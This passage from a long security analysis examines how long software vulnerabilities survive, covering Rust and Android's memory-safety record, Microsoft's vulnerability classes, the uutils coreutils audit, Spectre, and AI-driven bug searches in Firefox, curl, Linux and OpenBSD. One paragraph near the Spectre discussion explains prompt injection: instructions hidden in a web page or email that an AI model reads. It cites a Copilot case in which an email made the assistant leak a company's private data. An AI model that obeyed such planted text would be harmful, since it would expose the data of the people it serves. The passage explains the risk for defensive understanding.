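Alexopoulos and colleagues also compared the age of vulnerable code with that of ordinary code in the same projects. The vulnerable code was younger on average, and in some projects the gap was widening. If vulnerabilities were spread evenly over all the lines and people found them at random, the two ages would be about the same. A widening gap suggests that old code in those projects has become cleaner than new code, and the researchers propose treating it as a sign of maturity. It isn't proof, because the gap would also appear if people mostly searched recent code.

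Within a single project, lifetimes did not differ significantly between types of vulnerability. Lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities also did not fall significantly after a project began using fuzzers. This can be consistent with the speed at which OSS-Fuzz catches new bugs, because fuzzers affect the average age in both directions. They lower it by catching some new mistakes within days and raise it by uncovering old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues call for more research on this point.

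In January 2026, Jenny Guanni Qu of the investment firm Pebblebed published a much larger analysis, covering 125,183 bugs from 20 years of Linux kernel history, as reported in It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*. The average bug took 2.1 years to find, and the longest-lived was a buffer overflow in the networking code. That average is close to the 1.8 years of 2001 and a little below the 2.5 to 3 years of the 2011 series. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two earlier studies covered only a few kinds of bug and corrected for those not yet fixed. Qu's analysis includes only bugs that have been fixed, so 2.1 years is probably too low. Even so, 25 years of better analysers and several years of constant fuzzing do not seem to have made the typical kernel bug much shorter-lived.

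## Memory-safe languages, and whether vulnerabilities move to other classes

Memory-safe languages prevent programmers from writing many of the flaws that fuzzers, analysers and auditors look for. Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities for which Microsoft issued CVE records. Microsoft acknowledged in *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) that this share had hardly changed in more than a decade, despite better tools and training. A language that prevents memory errors should therefore considerably reduce the number of vulnerabilities, unless other kinds of flaw take their place.

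### How Rust blocks memory errors

If a C program reads the twelfth element of a ten-element array, it gets whatever is at that position in memory. Rust tracks every array's length, and its compiler inserts a check wherever it can't tell in advance that the position is valid. If the check fails, the program stops with an error called a panic.

A use-after-free occurs when a program frees memory and later uses an old pointer to it. If the program has stored something else there in the meantime, it reads or overwrites the new contents, which an attacker may be able to choose. Rust prevents this before the program runs. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. The compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the value, or in which one part of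 the code could change the value while another part still holds a reference to it.

Suppose a program holds a reference to the first customer in a list and then adds a customer. If the list no longer fits in its block of memory, the program moves it to a larger block and releases the old one, leaving the reference pointing to released memory. A C++ compiler will usually accept this program, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years, but a Rust compiler rejects it if the program uses the reference after adding the customer.

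*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports that none of the 18 applicable known vulnerabilities (CVEs) led to memory corruption after researchers translated the C programs into Rust. The translated programs ran normally, exited with an error, or ran out of memory or stack space, so some of the flaws could still take a service down. Arithmetic errors also remain possible. When a number grows too large for its field, Rust's test builds panic, but its release builds silently wrap it around to a small number. Bounds checks then stop the wrong number from causing access outside valid memory, though the program may still act on it.

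Rust's compiler cannot check some operations, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe", where they may follow raw pointers that the compiler has not checked. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block, but a mistake there can corrupt memory as it can in C.

Safe Rust also does not prevent some of the logic errors behind memory vulnerabilities. *A Star is Reborn* (2026), which presents a Rust version of the interpreter for the PHP web language, examined 173 old memory vulnerabilities that affected PHP 5.0.0. At least 56 of them, about a third, involved logic errors that safe Rust alone would not prevent. A program that manages its own storage can recreate a use-after-free inside a valid array. For example, a program might keep user records in numbered slots, delete the record in slot 7 and give the slot to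 someone else, while another part of the program still uses "slot 7" to refer to the first user. Every access is within bounds, so all of Rust's checks pass, and the program shows one user's data to another.

### What happened in Android

Google's Android is the best documented case of a large codebase changing languages. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust. It left most of the existing C and C++ alone except for bug fixes. Android 13, in 2022, was the first release in which most new code was written in memory-safe languages.

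Google (2022) reported the number of high- and critical-severity memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins. The bulletins list flaws that Google's staff found and flaws that outsiders reported for a reward. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
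| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |

The 2024 figure is Google's projection from September of that year, when it had recorded 27 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Despite the overall decline, the count rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributed to an unusually large number of reports that year. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

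Google notes that correlation doesn't prove causation. Over the same years, it also introduced a hardened memory allocator, which makes many memory errors harder to exploit, and fuzzed its old code more. But other projects that adopted such tools saw no comparable change in their mix of vulnerabilities, and more fuzzing should have raised the number of memory errors found, at least for a while. This makes Android's decline better evidence than OpenBSD's, where people may have searched less over time.

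### Why the old code did not have to change

Memory errors fell even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. People find and fix them over time, so code that nobody changes becomes cleaner. If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, then the density of vulnerabilities in code of age *t*, compared with new code, is

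e^(−*t*/λ)

In Android and the Chromium browser, the average vulnerability lifetime λ was about 2.5 years, which corresponds to a half-life of about 1.7 years. At that rate, new code has 7.4 times the vulnerability density of five-year-old code. With the lifetime of about four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found across open-source projects, the ratio would be 3.4.

Google tested the idea by simulating a codebase that doubles in size every six years. Vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, and new code takes ten years to move to memory-safe languages, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Programmers change old code only to fix bugs. By the final year there is more unsafe code than at the start, yet it contains far fewer memory errors, because most errors are in recently written code and the amount of recent unsafe code shrinks long before the total does.

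The same formula gives a rough check on Android's record. If the team had written no new memory errors after 2019, a lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut the yearly count from 223 to about 67 in 2022 and about 30 in 2024. The actual count for 2022 was 85, and Google's projection for 2024 was 36. Both are close to that limit, even though Android's developers were still adding C++ throughout. Google also found that the real decline was steeper than in its simulation, perhaps because the team was making its C and C++ safer at the same time.

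The exponential curve is the weak point because it assumes that every vulnerability is equally likely to be found in any given year. In a real program, the ones that are hard to find last longer, so the decline should slow down. This happened in OpenBSD, where the rate of reports about old code fell by only about half in seven and a half years. An exponential decline with an average lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut it by 95%. The measured lifetimes also leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

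The half-life therefore describes how quickly reports decline under the search methods of the time. Errors in old code remain until someone fixes them, and a stronger method could find some that earlier searchers missed. Android's record is strong evidence that the team reduced the number of new memory errors, but weaker evidence that the number still hidden in its old C++ fell by as much as the reports did.

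### One near-miss in five million lines

By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust and had never shipped a memory-safety vulnerability in that code. The one near miss was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-reading library, that would have let a program write past the end of a buffer. The team caught it before release and assigned it CVE-2025-48530 so that the fix would get high priority. Android's allocator would have limited the damage anyway, because it puts inaccessible regions of memory around large buffers, and the overflow ran into one and crashed the program.

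If the near-miss is counted as a vulnerability, Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. Vander Stoep calls this a more than thousandfold reduction.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards Rust. The Rust rate is estimated from a single event, so the true rate could plausibly be five or six times higher. Most of the Rust code is also only a few years old, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Because flaws last 2.5 years on average, correcting for this would raise the figure by a factor of two or three at most. The C and C++ figure may also be too high for ordinary code. In 2022, Google attributed densities of that size to components such as Bluetooth and media playback, which handle untrusted data and attract a lot of scrutiny. Even with all these corrections, the gap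 would still be very wide.

Unsafe blocks have produced fewer vulnerabilities than sceptics feared. They contain about 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they should contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the team had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because reviewers look harder at unsafe blocks, and because programmers keep them small and separate, so a reviewer can check each one without understanding the whole program. The ultra-wideband radio software in Android 13, for example, had two uses of unsafe code.

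### When a share rises and nothing gets worse

Android's percentages need the same caution as the opening section's example of missing permission checks. In 2019, about 76 of every 100 Android vulnerabilities were memory errors. If developers cut those 76 to 8, the other 24 would rise from 24% to 75% of the total, even though their number hadn't changed.

A steady percentage can also mislead. Memory errors remained around 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2019, but the number of memory errors rose about fivefold.

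Testing whether vulnerabilities have shifted to other classes requires the absolute number in each class, adjusted for how much code there is and how hard people search it. If a class's count doubles only because the codebase doubled or because twice as many people are looking for it, the class hasn't become more common in the code.

Android meets the first part of this test for a shift, because other vulnerabilities increased from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022 while memory errors fell by 138. If Android's code grew as fast as the codebase in Google's simulation, that growth alone would have raised the count of other vulnerabilities to about 100 in 2022 and about 125 in 2024. The actual count for 2022 is well above that, but the estimate for 2024 is roughly in line with it. On these figures, Android had at most a temporary excess of other vulnerabilities.

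Search effort is harder to adjust for, because Google doesn't report how many hours people spend looking for each kind of flaw. One hint is that the total number of vulnerabilities in the bulletins stayed at around 20 a month from 2019 to 2022, even as the mix of types changed greatly. That would make sense if the total depended mostly on how many people were searching. As memory errors became scarcer, those people would have found more of the other flaws that the code had contained all along. Google also attributes part of the change to where outsiders look. Apps reach most of Android through interfaces written in Java, so outsiders search there, and the flaws in Java code are largely errors of logic.

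Android's developers undo medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. If Rust programmers simply made other mistakes instead of memory errors, the two rates should be about the same, so the gap suggests that Rust code has fewer defects in general. The comparison covers Google's own developers, many of whom write both languages. The evidence is indirect, because most undone changes have nothing to do with security.

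The remaining flaws also tend to be less dangerous. In 2022, memory errors were 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. An attacker who bypasses a permission check usually gets one kind of information and generally needs an app on the phone already, while one who corrupts memory may take over a whole process and everything it can reach. Replacing a memory error with a permission flaw would therefore be an improvement even if the total number of vulnerabilities stayed the same.

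The 2026 bulletins can't be used to extend this series. Since July 2025, Google's monthly bulletins have included only flaws it considers high-risk, as Android Authority reported, and most others wait for larger quarterly releases. Monthly totals now vary widely. Google fixed one vulnerability in January 2026, none in February and 129 in March, the most in a month since April 2018, according to CyberScoop. It fixed 25 in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). The bulletins also cover parts from suppliers such as the chipmaker Qualcomm. These totals show a surge, but not whether memory errors or other classes caused it.

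### How Microsoft's memory errors changed shape

Reports of one class of vulnerability may fall while reports of another rise for several reasons. People who look for vulnerabilities may have turned to other classes and be reporting flaws that were already there. Attackers may have turned to other classes, which changes the list of exploited vulnerabilities but not necessarily which vulnerabilities exist. Or researchers may have recognised a kind of flaw that nobody had looked for. None of these means that removing memory errors creates other errors.

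Microsoft's record shows how strongly searchers and attackers can respond to defences. The company has long added mitigations to its C and C++ programs, features that leave the bugs in place but make them harder to exploit. Matt Miller (2019), in *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, describes a move over two decades from stack overflows that were easy to exploit to expensive chains of several exploits. Slides from Microsoft (2020) break the company's CVE records down by cause:

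| Cause | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack corruption | 31 | 25 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Heap corruption | 37 | 63 | 27 | 106 | 130 |
| Use-after-free | 10 | 44 | 184 | 85 | 98 |
| Type confusion | 4 | 19 | 24 | 71 | 81 |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 6 | 11 | 9 | 93 | 40 |
| Reading past the end of heap memory | 1 | 9 | 16 | 88 | 94 |
| All other causes | 39 | 51 | 50 | 179 | 216 |
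| Total | 128 | 222 | 313 | 629 | 670 |

The stack is the memory where a program keeps a function's local data and the address to return to when the function ends. An attacker who overflows a buffer there can replace that address and redirect the program. Compilers began placing a secret value in front of the address and adding code that stops the program if the value has changed by the time the function is about to return. Reports of stack corruption fell from 31 in 2006 to one in 2015.

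The secret value doesn't protect the heap, which holds data that has to outlast a single function. Reports of use-after-free, which mostly affects the heap, rose from 15 in 2012 to 184 in 2014. Microsoft then changed its browsers to free certain memory only when nothing seemed to point to it. Use-after-free reports fell from 183 in 2015 to 93 in 2016, while reports of type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, rose from 23 to 81 by 2018.

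Type confusion is harder to block than the other errors because the memory is valid and still in use, but the program misreads its contents, for example by treating a number as a pointer. *CastGuard* (Black Hat, 2022) explains that tools can detect the consequences but can't reliably detect the confusion itself.

Most classes would have grown anyway, because Microsoft had more software and more people searching it in 2019 than in 2006. The row for all other causes gives a rough idea of how much, since defences against memory corruption shouldn't affect it. The count in that row grew 5.5-fold, while use-after-free grew about tenfold, type confusion grew twentyfold (from only four reports), and stack corruption fell by about two thirds. By this rough measure, the mix of memory errors shifted.

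These classes all arise because C and C++ leave it to the programmer to use memory correctly. Blocking one way of exploiting a memory error leaves the others available, so bug-finders and attackers could switch between them without learning new skills. Microsoft's slides rate Rust as a complete solution for all the memory errors in the table and for race conditions in memory access, but not for arithmetic errors. Anyone blocked by safe Rust's rules would have to look for a different kind of mistake.

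Attackers can also attack without exploiting a vulnerability. According to Microsoft's slides, exploits had become so expensive that many attackers had switched to social engineering, such as tricking people into giving away their passwords. That switch does not change the vulnerabilities in the software.

*Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (2024) predicts that attackers will turn to injection, race conditions and information leaks as memory errors become scarce. Android showed little sign of this by 2022. Memory errors made up 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited over the previous few years, far more than their share of the vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins. Memory errors were still plentiful in those years, so the figure may not yet reflect a change that had already started.

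### What went wrong in a Rust rewrite

Android mostly kept its old code, but some projects replace a whole C program with a new one in Rust. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, did this in release 25.10 with most of its coreutils, the basic commands for copying, moving, deleting and listing files. It replaced the traditional C versions from the GNU project with a Rust rewrite called uutils.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security firm Zellic to audit the new commands between December 2025 and March 2026. Zellic found 113 issues, 73 in the most sensitive commands and 40 in the rest, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. Of the 73, seven were critical and eleven were high-impact, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*. Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs. None was a memory error, as the Rust consultancy corrode pointed out in *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*.

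The largest group consisted of races over file names. The *install* command, for example, deleted the old copy of a file and then created a new one under the same name. Between the two steps, another user with access to the folder could put a symbolic link there, a small file that redirects to another file. If an administrator was running the command and the link pointed to the system's password file, the command would overwrite that file. Every memory access in this sequence is valid, so the compiler does not reject the program. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) lists descriptions of the flaws, and at least nine concern races of this kind.

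Other flaws came from misunderstood rules. The *rm* command refused to delete the current folder if the user called it ".", but deleted it if the user wrote "./". The command *kill -1* stopped every process the user could see, whereas the GNU version treats the same input as an incomplete instruction. The *sort* command crashed when a file's name wasn't valid text in the standard encoding, so anyone who could create such a file could halt an automated job. The most serious flaw was in *chroot*, which confines a program to one folder. It loaded software from that folder while it still had administrator rights, so anyone able to write to the folder could take over the machine.

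The GNU commands' release notes from 2021 to 2026, by contrast, include at least nine memory errors, such as a heap overwrite in *split*. By raw counts, the comparison looks like a shift to other classes of vulnerability, with races and logic errors replacing memory errors.

The counts are misleading, though, because Zellic examined only the Rust version. Nobody knows what the same auditors would have found in the GNU commands with the same effort. GNU's programmers have had about forty years to find and fix their own races, and anyone rewriting the commands, in any language, would have had to relearn some of those lessons. Many of the 44 flaws arose where the new commands behaved differently from the old ones and existing scripts relied on the old behaviour. corrode adds that Zellic's audit found no memory errors, though that doesn't prove there are none.

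Rust eliminated memory errors but made the races easier to write. Its standard library makes it easiest to refer to a file by name, and the system looks the name up again each time, so an attacker can swap the file between lookups. C programmers more often open a file or folder once and keep using the open handle, which an attacker can't swap. Rust has functions that do this too, and the uutils developers have been switching to them.

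The repairs took time. Ubuntu 26.04 shipped in April with the GNU versions of *cp*, *mv* and *rm* because of the races. At the start of May, Funk found three of the flaws still present in a fully updated 26.04 system. Funk works on the GNU commands and acknowledges that this may have led to overestimating the flaws. In July, Ubuntu switched *cp* back to the GNU version again. By November it had fixed one of the races in *mv* in both 26.04 and 26.10, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026).

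Fuzzing results show a similar pattern. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) compared bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in projects written in different languages. Fuzzers found plenty of bugs in Rust projects, but OSS-Fuzz classed fewer than 10% of them as vulnerabilities. C and C++ had higher shares, and Java had the highest. Rust's low share is evidence that it turns many dangerous errors into harmless ones, but it gives almost no indication of how many logic errors remain, because fuzzers rarely detect a race over file names or a missing permission check. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos make the broader point that each language makes some classes of vulnerability possible and others impossible, so in principle one could predict from a language's design which classes to expect.

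### Kinds of flaw that nobody was counting

Some classes of vulnerability appear in the records late because nobody had recognised them earlier. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of vulnerabilities in processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions the program will need next and runs them early. If the guess was wrong, the processor throws away the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can work out which memory the processor accessed by measuring how long later reads take.

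One form of Spectre exploits the bounds checks that Rust relies on for memory safety. Before a program reads an array element, it checks that the position lies within the array. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the element early, even when the position is far outside the array. The check then fails and the program behaves correctly, but the early read has changed the cache in a way that lets an attacker learn something about the forbidden data. Safe Rust code can have this flaw, and so can formally verified code if the model used to verify it leaves out the cache.

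Since the 1990s, processors have run some instructions early, before knowing whether they are needed. In 2018, the number of recorded vulnerabilities caused by this practice went from zero to several within days, although the chips hadn't changed. A count of that year's CVE records would show a new class of vulnerability, but the flaws were more than twenty years old.

Prompt injection is possible whatever programming language the software is written in. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or email that the model will read. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022. In June 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an email could make the assistant leak a company's private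 data without anyone clicking on anything.

Prompt injection could barely have existed before companies connected language models to people's mailboxes and files, whereas Spectre was already present in old hardware when it was reported. Most of the growth in prompt injection therefore comes from new software, and each new product that lets a model read strangers' text can add to it. Report dates alone would not show this difference. Eliminating memory errors didn't cause either class.

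## What AI searches found in code already searched for years

Firefox, curl, the Linux kernel and OpenBSD are among the most scrutinized programs, so if any old code has run low on vulnerabilities, theirs should have. In 2026 AI systems found previously unknown vulnerabilities in all four, some more than twenty years old. Large finds alone don't show whether vulnerabilities are running out, because a new method produces a surge at first. Better evidence would come from running the same system again to see whether it finds fewer, then trying a better model or workflow to see whether it finds more.

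### How an AI search runs

Mozilla's engineers use their judgement and automated signals to choose which files to search. Mozilla then runs many copies of the model at once, each on its own temporary virtual machine with one target file. Each copy reads the code, proposes a way it could fail, writes a test and runs it. Mozilla's staff then remove duplicates, rate the severity of the bugs and write the fixes.

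*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how OpenAI splits the work between specialised agents. Scout agents pick out promising parts of the kernel, and analyst agents look for suspicious logic there. Triage agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated machine. A last group checks whether an attacker could use the flaw and drafts a patch for people to review.

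A fuzzer finds a flaw only if it happens to generate an input that triggers it, and an analyser finds only patterns that someone has written rules for. An agent can work out what the code is for and reason backwards from a possible mistake to the conditions that would expose it. One of the Firefox flaws was in the code that restyles XML documents and was 20 years old. It appeared only when one table lookup triggered a second, and the second made the browser move the table while the first was still using it. To find it, a fuzzer would have had to generate a valid stylesheet with exactly that nesting.

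In another flaw, which involved no faulty memory access, Firefox's privileged main process would decode a wallpaper image for the restricted process that displays web pages. This is a mistake because an attacker may already control the restricted process, and image decoders are a common source of vulnerabilities. To notice the flaw, a searcher has to know which parts of the browser should distrust which others. Mozilla says this kind of reasoning is difficult to automate.

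### Firefox

In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and Firefox 148 fixed 22 of them. Mozilla then built its own pipeline on top of its fuzzing system and began by using Opus 4.6 to look for ways to escape the browser's sandbox. When Claude Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla ran it in the same pipeline and found the 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

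Throughout 2025, Firefox had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mozilla gives the origin of the April fixes, though it describes the three middle groups only as rough thirds of 111:

| Origin of the security bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
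| Other AI models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Fuzzing and other established techniques alone (fourth row) produced more fixes than Firefox had shipped from all sources in a typical month of 2025, so the older methods had not exhausted the bugs they could find before the AI models arrived.

Mozilla credits the jump from 22 to 271 to both the new model and its own improvements in directing the search. Anthropic ran a cleaner comparison of the two models, which were only a few months apart, on a related task. It asked each model to turn vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times. The test measured skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, which is different from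 skill at finding them.

In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs and that its scans still concentrated on particular files and functions. Six months later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model that had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that all 81 were high-severity and that the model also showed 30 known bugs to be more serious than Mozilla had thought.

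Mozilla had rated 180 of the 271 April bugs as high severity. After about half a year of further work on the browser, a different company's model found 81 more, nearly half as many. The drop from 180 to 81 doesn't establish a trend, because nobody has published how much effort went into either search, and some of the 81 may be in code written after April.

Firefox offers one good example of a design change that stopped a supply of vulnerabilities. Outside researchers had escaped its sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the template objects from which JavaScript builds other objects, in the privileged process. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each reported bug. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed. Gaynor recommends this kind of change, and it worked against a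 model far more persistent than the researchers whose reports had led to it.

### curl

curl is much smaller, with about 176,000 lines of C, and its maintainers had fixed more than 12,500 bugs in over 270 releases by the time of Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*. Its run of serious AI reports began on 11 August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent reported a real vulnerability. AISLE, a company that sells an AI analyser, went on to find five more, and curl's developers now use its product themselves.

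In May 2026 Stenberg accepted an offer to have Mythos Preview search curl's 176,000 lines of code. It found only one vulnerability, as heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports, and Stenberg judged it low severity. The same model had just found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That month, someone could reasonably have cited curl as an example of a program that had run out of vulnerabilities.

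By October, 22 more flaws were awaiting release. Stenberg described 21 as less serious and one as "rather significant", serious enough for the project to bring its next release forward by a few weeks. Since the flaws people report in curl are mostly years old, most of the 22 were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview read it. The May scan therefore seems to show only that a single run of one system had found about as much as it could.

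Between May and October, the changes were mainly in the number of people searching and the variety of their tools. curl had stopped paying for reports because it received so many worthless AI-written ones, then returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by Stenberg, the number of reports doubled again, nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance, and the share that were real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%. Stenberg expected close to 50 CVE records for curl in 2026, the most in its history.

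Most of these flaws are minor. In one AI scan of curl, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and said they tended to be things no user had ever run into. curl's record fits a program in which serious flaws have become rare but small ones have not, though October's early release is a reason for caution about that reading.

### The Linux kernel

Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told a security conference that the coding assistant Claude Code had found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit over a network. One was 23 years old, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

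OpenAI's searches looked for local privilege escalations, flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. By June it had 24 working exploits of this kind, The Hacker News (2026) reported. In July its general model GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166. In October GPT-6 Cyber, using the same software harness, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. It also demonstrated 219 information leaks, according to Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*. Fikar notes that developers had been patching the Linux kernel throughout.

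Three months later, after repairs, the new search found nearly six times as many exploits. This is the clearest case of a better model reviving discovery in code that had already been searched. New code can hardly explain the increase, since programmers would have had to add hundreds of exploitable flaws in one summer. But both figures count exploits, so part of the increase may come from the later model being better at exploiting flaws that Sol had also noticed. The budgets may also have differed.

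Unlike many of syzbot's reports, these 948 exploits don't require the attacker to start with administrator rights. A single run also reproduced more vulnerabilities than syzbot's yearly total of roughly 1,500 findings of all kinds.

The run cost $1.2 million in computing at OpenAI's list prices, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. That is about $1,280 per exploit, as *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes. The next exploit would cost more than the average, but when a way to take over a Linux machine costs about as much as a good laptop, the kernel is very far from running out of exploitable bugs.

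A better workflow can have much the same effect as a better model. A team at Arizona State University reported about 300 finds in the kernel, then 600, then 1,000 as it improved its workflow, compared with 479 for Claude Mythos. Totals from different teams aren't directly comparable because each team decides what counts as a separate find, but counting rules can't easily explain why the Arizona State team's own total more than tripled.

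The combined effect is visible in the kernel's own records. Between versions 6.9 and 6.19, developers fixed about 500 vulnerabilities with CVE records per release. Since version 7.0 the number has climbed to nearly 2,000, according to a graph that the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman shared and TechSpot (2026) described. Developers are therefore removing old flaws much faster than they used to, but the number of fixes per release shows no sign of levelling off.

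### OpenBSD

OpenBSD should be the hardest of the four to find flaws in, given its decades of auditing. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview through its search system on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000, and got several dozen findings. The most critical, a 27-year-old flaw in the code for internet connections, let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. By June, OpenAI had also found a 23-year-old use-after-free flaw in the part of the kernel that lets programs coordinate.

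Those ages date the two mistakes to about 1999 and 2003, so both were very likely in the code for at least part of the period from 1998 to 2005, over which Ozment and Schechter measured a halving in the rate of reports. Nobody reported either mistake for another two decades. The decline Ozment and Schechter measured was real, but it reflected what people could find at the time.

The price of finding bugs in OpenBSD gives little sign that its auditing helped. Forty findings for $20,000 would be $500 each, which is less than OpenAI paid for each kernel exploit, although a finding is a weaker result than a working exploit. The severity of the bugs is stronger evidence that the auditing helped. The worst result from a thousand runs on OpenBSD was a crash, while the Linux searches produced full control of the machine hundreds of times. But the Linux searches cost sixty times as much and used a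 newer model, so the difference may shrink if someone spends a million dollars on OpenBSD.

### The same system, run again

In these four histories the model, the workflow, the budget and the code often changed together. Smaller studies hold most of that still.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software on one version of a real gateway program that passes requests to language models. The program's flaws were not public at the time, so the models couldn't have remembered them. Each model rechecked its own findings and discarded those it no longer believed. The researchers then merged duplicates, reviewed the remaining findings and tried to confirm them with working demonstrations. They ran everything twice.

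Depending on the model, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found in its two runs combined. The second run therefore added about 10% to the first for the most consistent model and almost 50% for the least consistent. A flaw that turned up in one run had a 53% to 90% chance of turning up in the other.

An AI search can miss a flaw through bad luck, and repeating the search can catch it. If each run has a 53% chance of finding a flaw, four runs would all miss it only about one time in twenty. These figures overstate how well the method works, because they come from flaws that at least one run found. Flaws that a run has only a 1% chance of finding are mostly missing from the data.

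How quickly repeated runs stop producing new findings depends on the task the model is given. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tests a system that draws on past security patches to search for bugs in Pillow, a Python image library. In one stage, a model judges each entry on a fixed list of suspicious places. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, reported 134 findings in an average run, for $161. Ten such runs together covered 97 to 99% of what stronger models had reported, and no model had more than four findings that the ten runs lacked. With a fixed list, repeated runs of a small model could therefore nearly match a stronger one, and the search came close to saturation.

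On the same version of Pillow, ten runs of OpenAI's Codex security tool overlapped much less in their findings. The study treats this as a loose comparison because the two systems report findings at different stages. It also covers only one library and stops before any test that runs the code. Still, it is plausible that when a system chooses where to look and what to suspect, each run takes a different path, so new findings can keep coming long after a checklist would have run out.

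*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models below the frontier can find vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered, and it recommends that scanner tests report cumulative results over repeated runs. Across ten configurations of one analyser, people had to read only three or four findings for each vulnerability rediscovered after four passes. Success depended more on the program than on the class of vulnerability. The analyser did well on JavaScript and PHP applications and worst on large C programs that keep a lot of internal state, such as operating systems and servers. Kernels and browsers belong to that second group, so repeat passes should keep finding vulnerabilities in them the longest.

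### A different model

Searching with a different model usually turns up more new issues than running the same model again. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same instructions and checks (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats and false alarms, leaving 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

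Galea Curmi and Wilde found much more agreement between models. Only 14.3% of their 265 confirmed flaws, or about 38, came from just one model. This is partly because they used 24 configurations rather than three, which gave each flaw far more chances to be found a second time. They also counted confirmed flaws in a single modest codebase, whereas Echo counted potential flaws across three projects, and models rarely share any false alarms that remain in such a count. Still, their best single configuration found only 60% of the total in two runs.

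These gaps can arise because a model never inspects the faulty code or because it inspects the code and doesn't recognize the fault. In the Windows tests by Kim and colleagues, each model inspected only 9 to 27% of a component's functions on average, so it could have missed many bugs by never inspecting the code. Failing to recognize the fault was also common, since each model had inspected 40 to 71% of the functions at the root of the bugs it failed to report.

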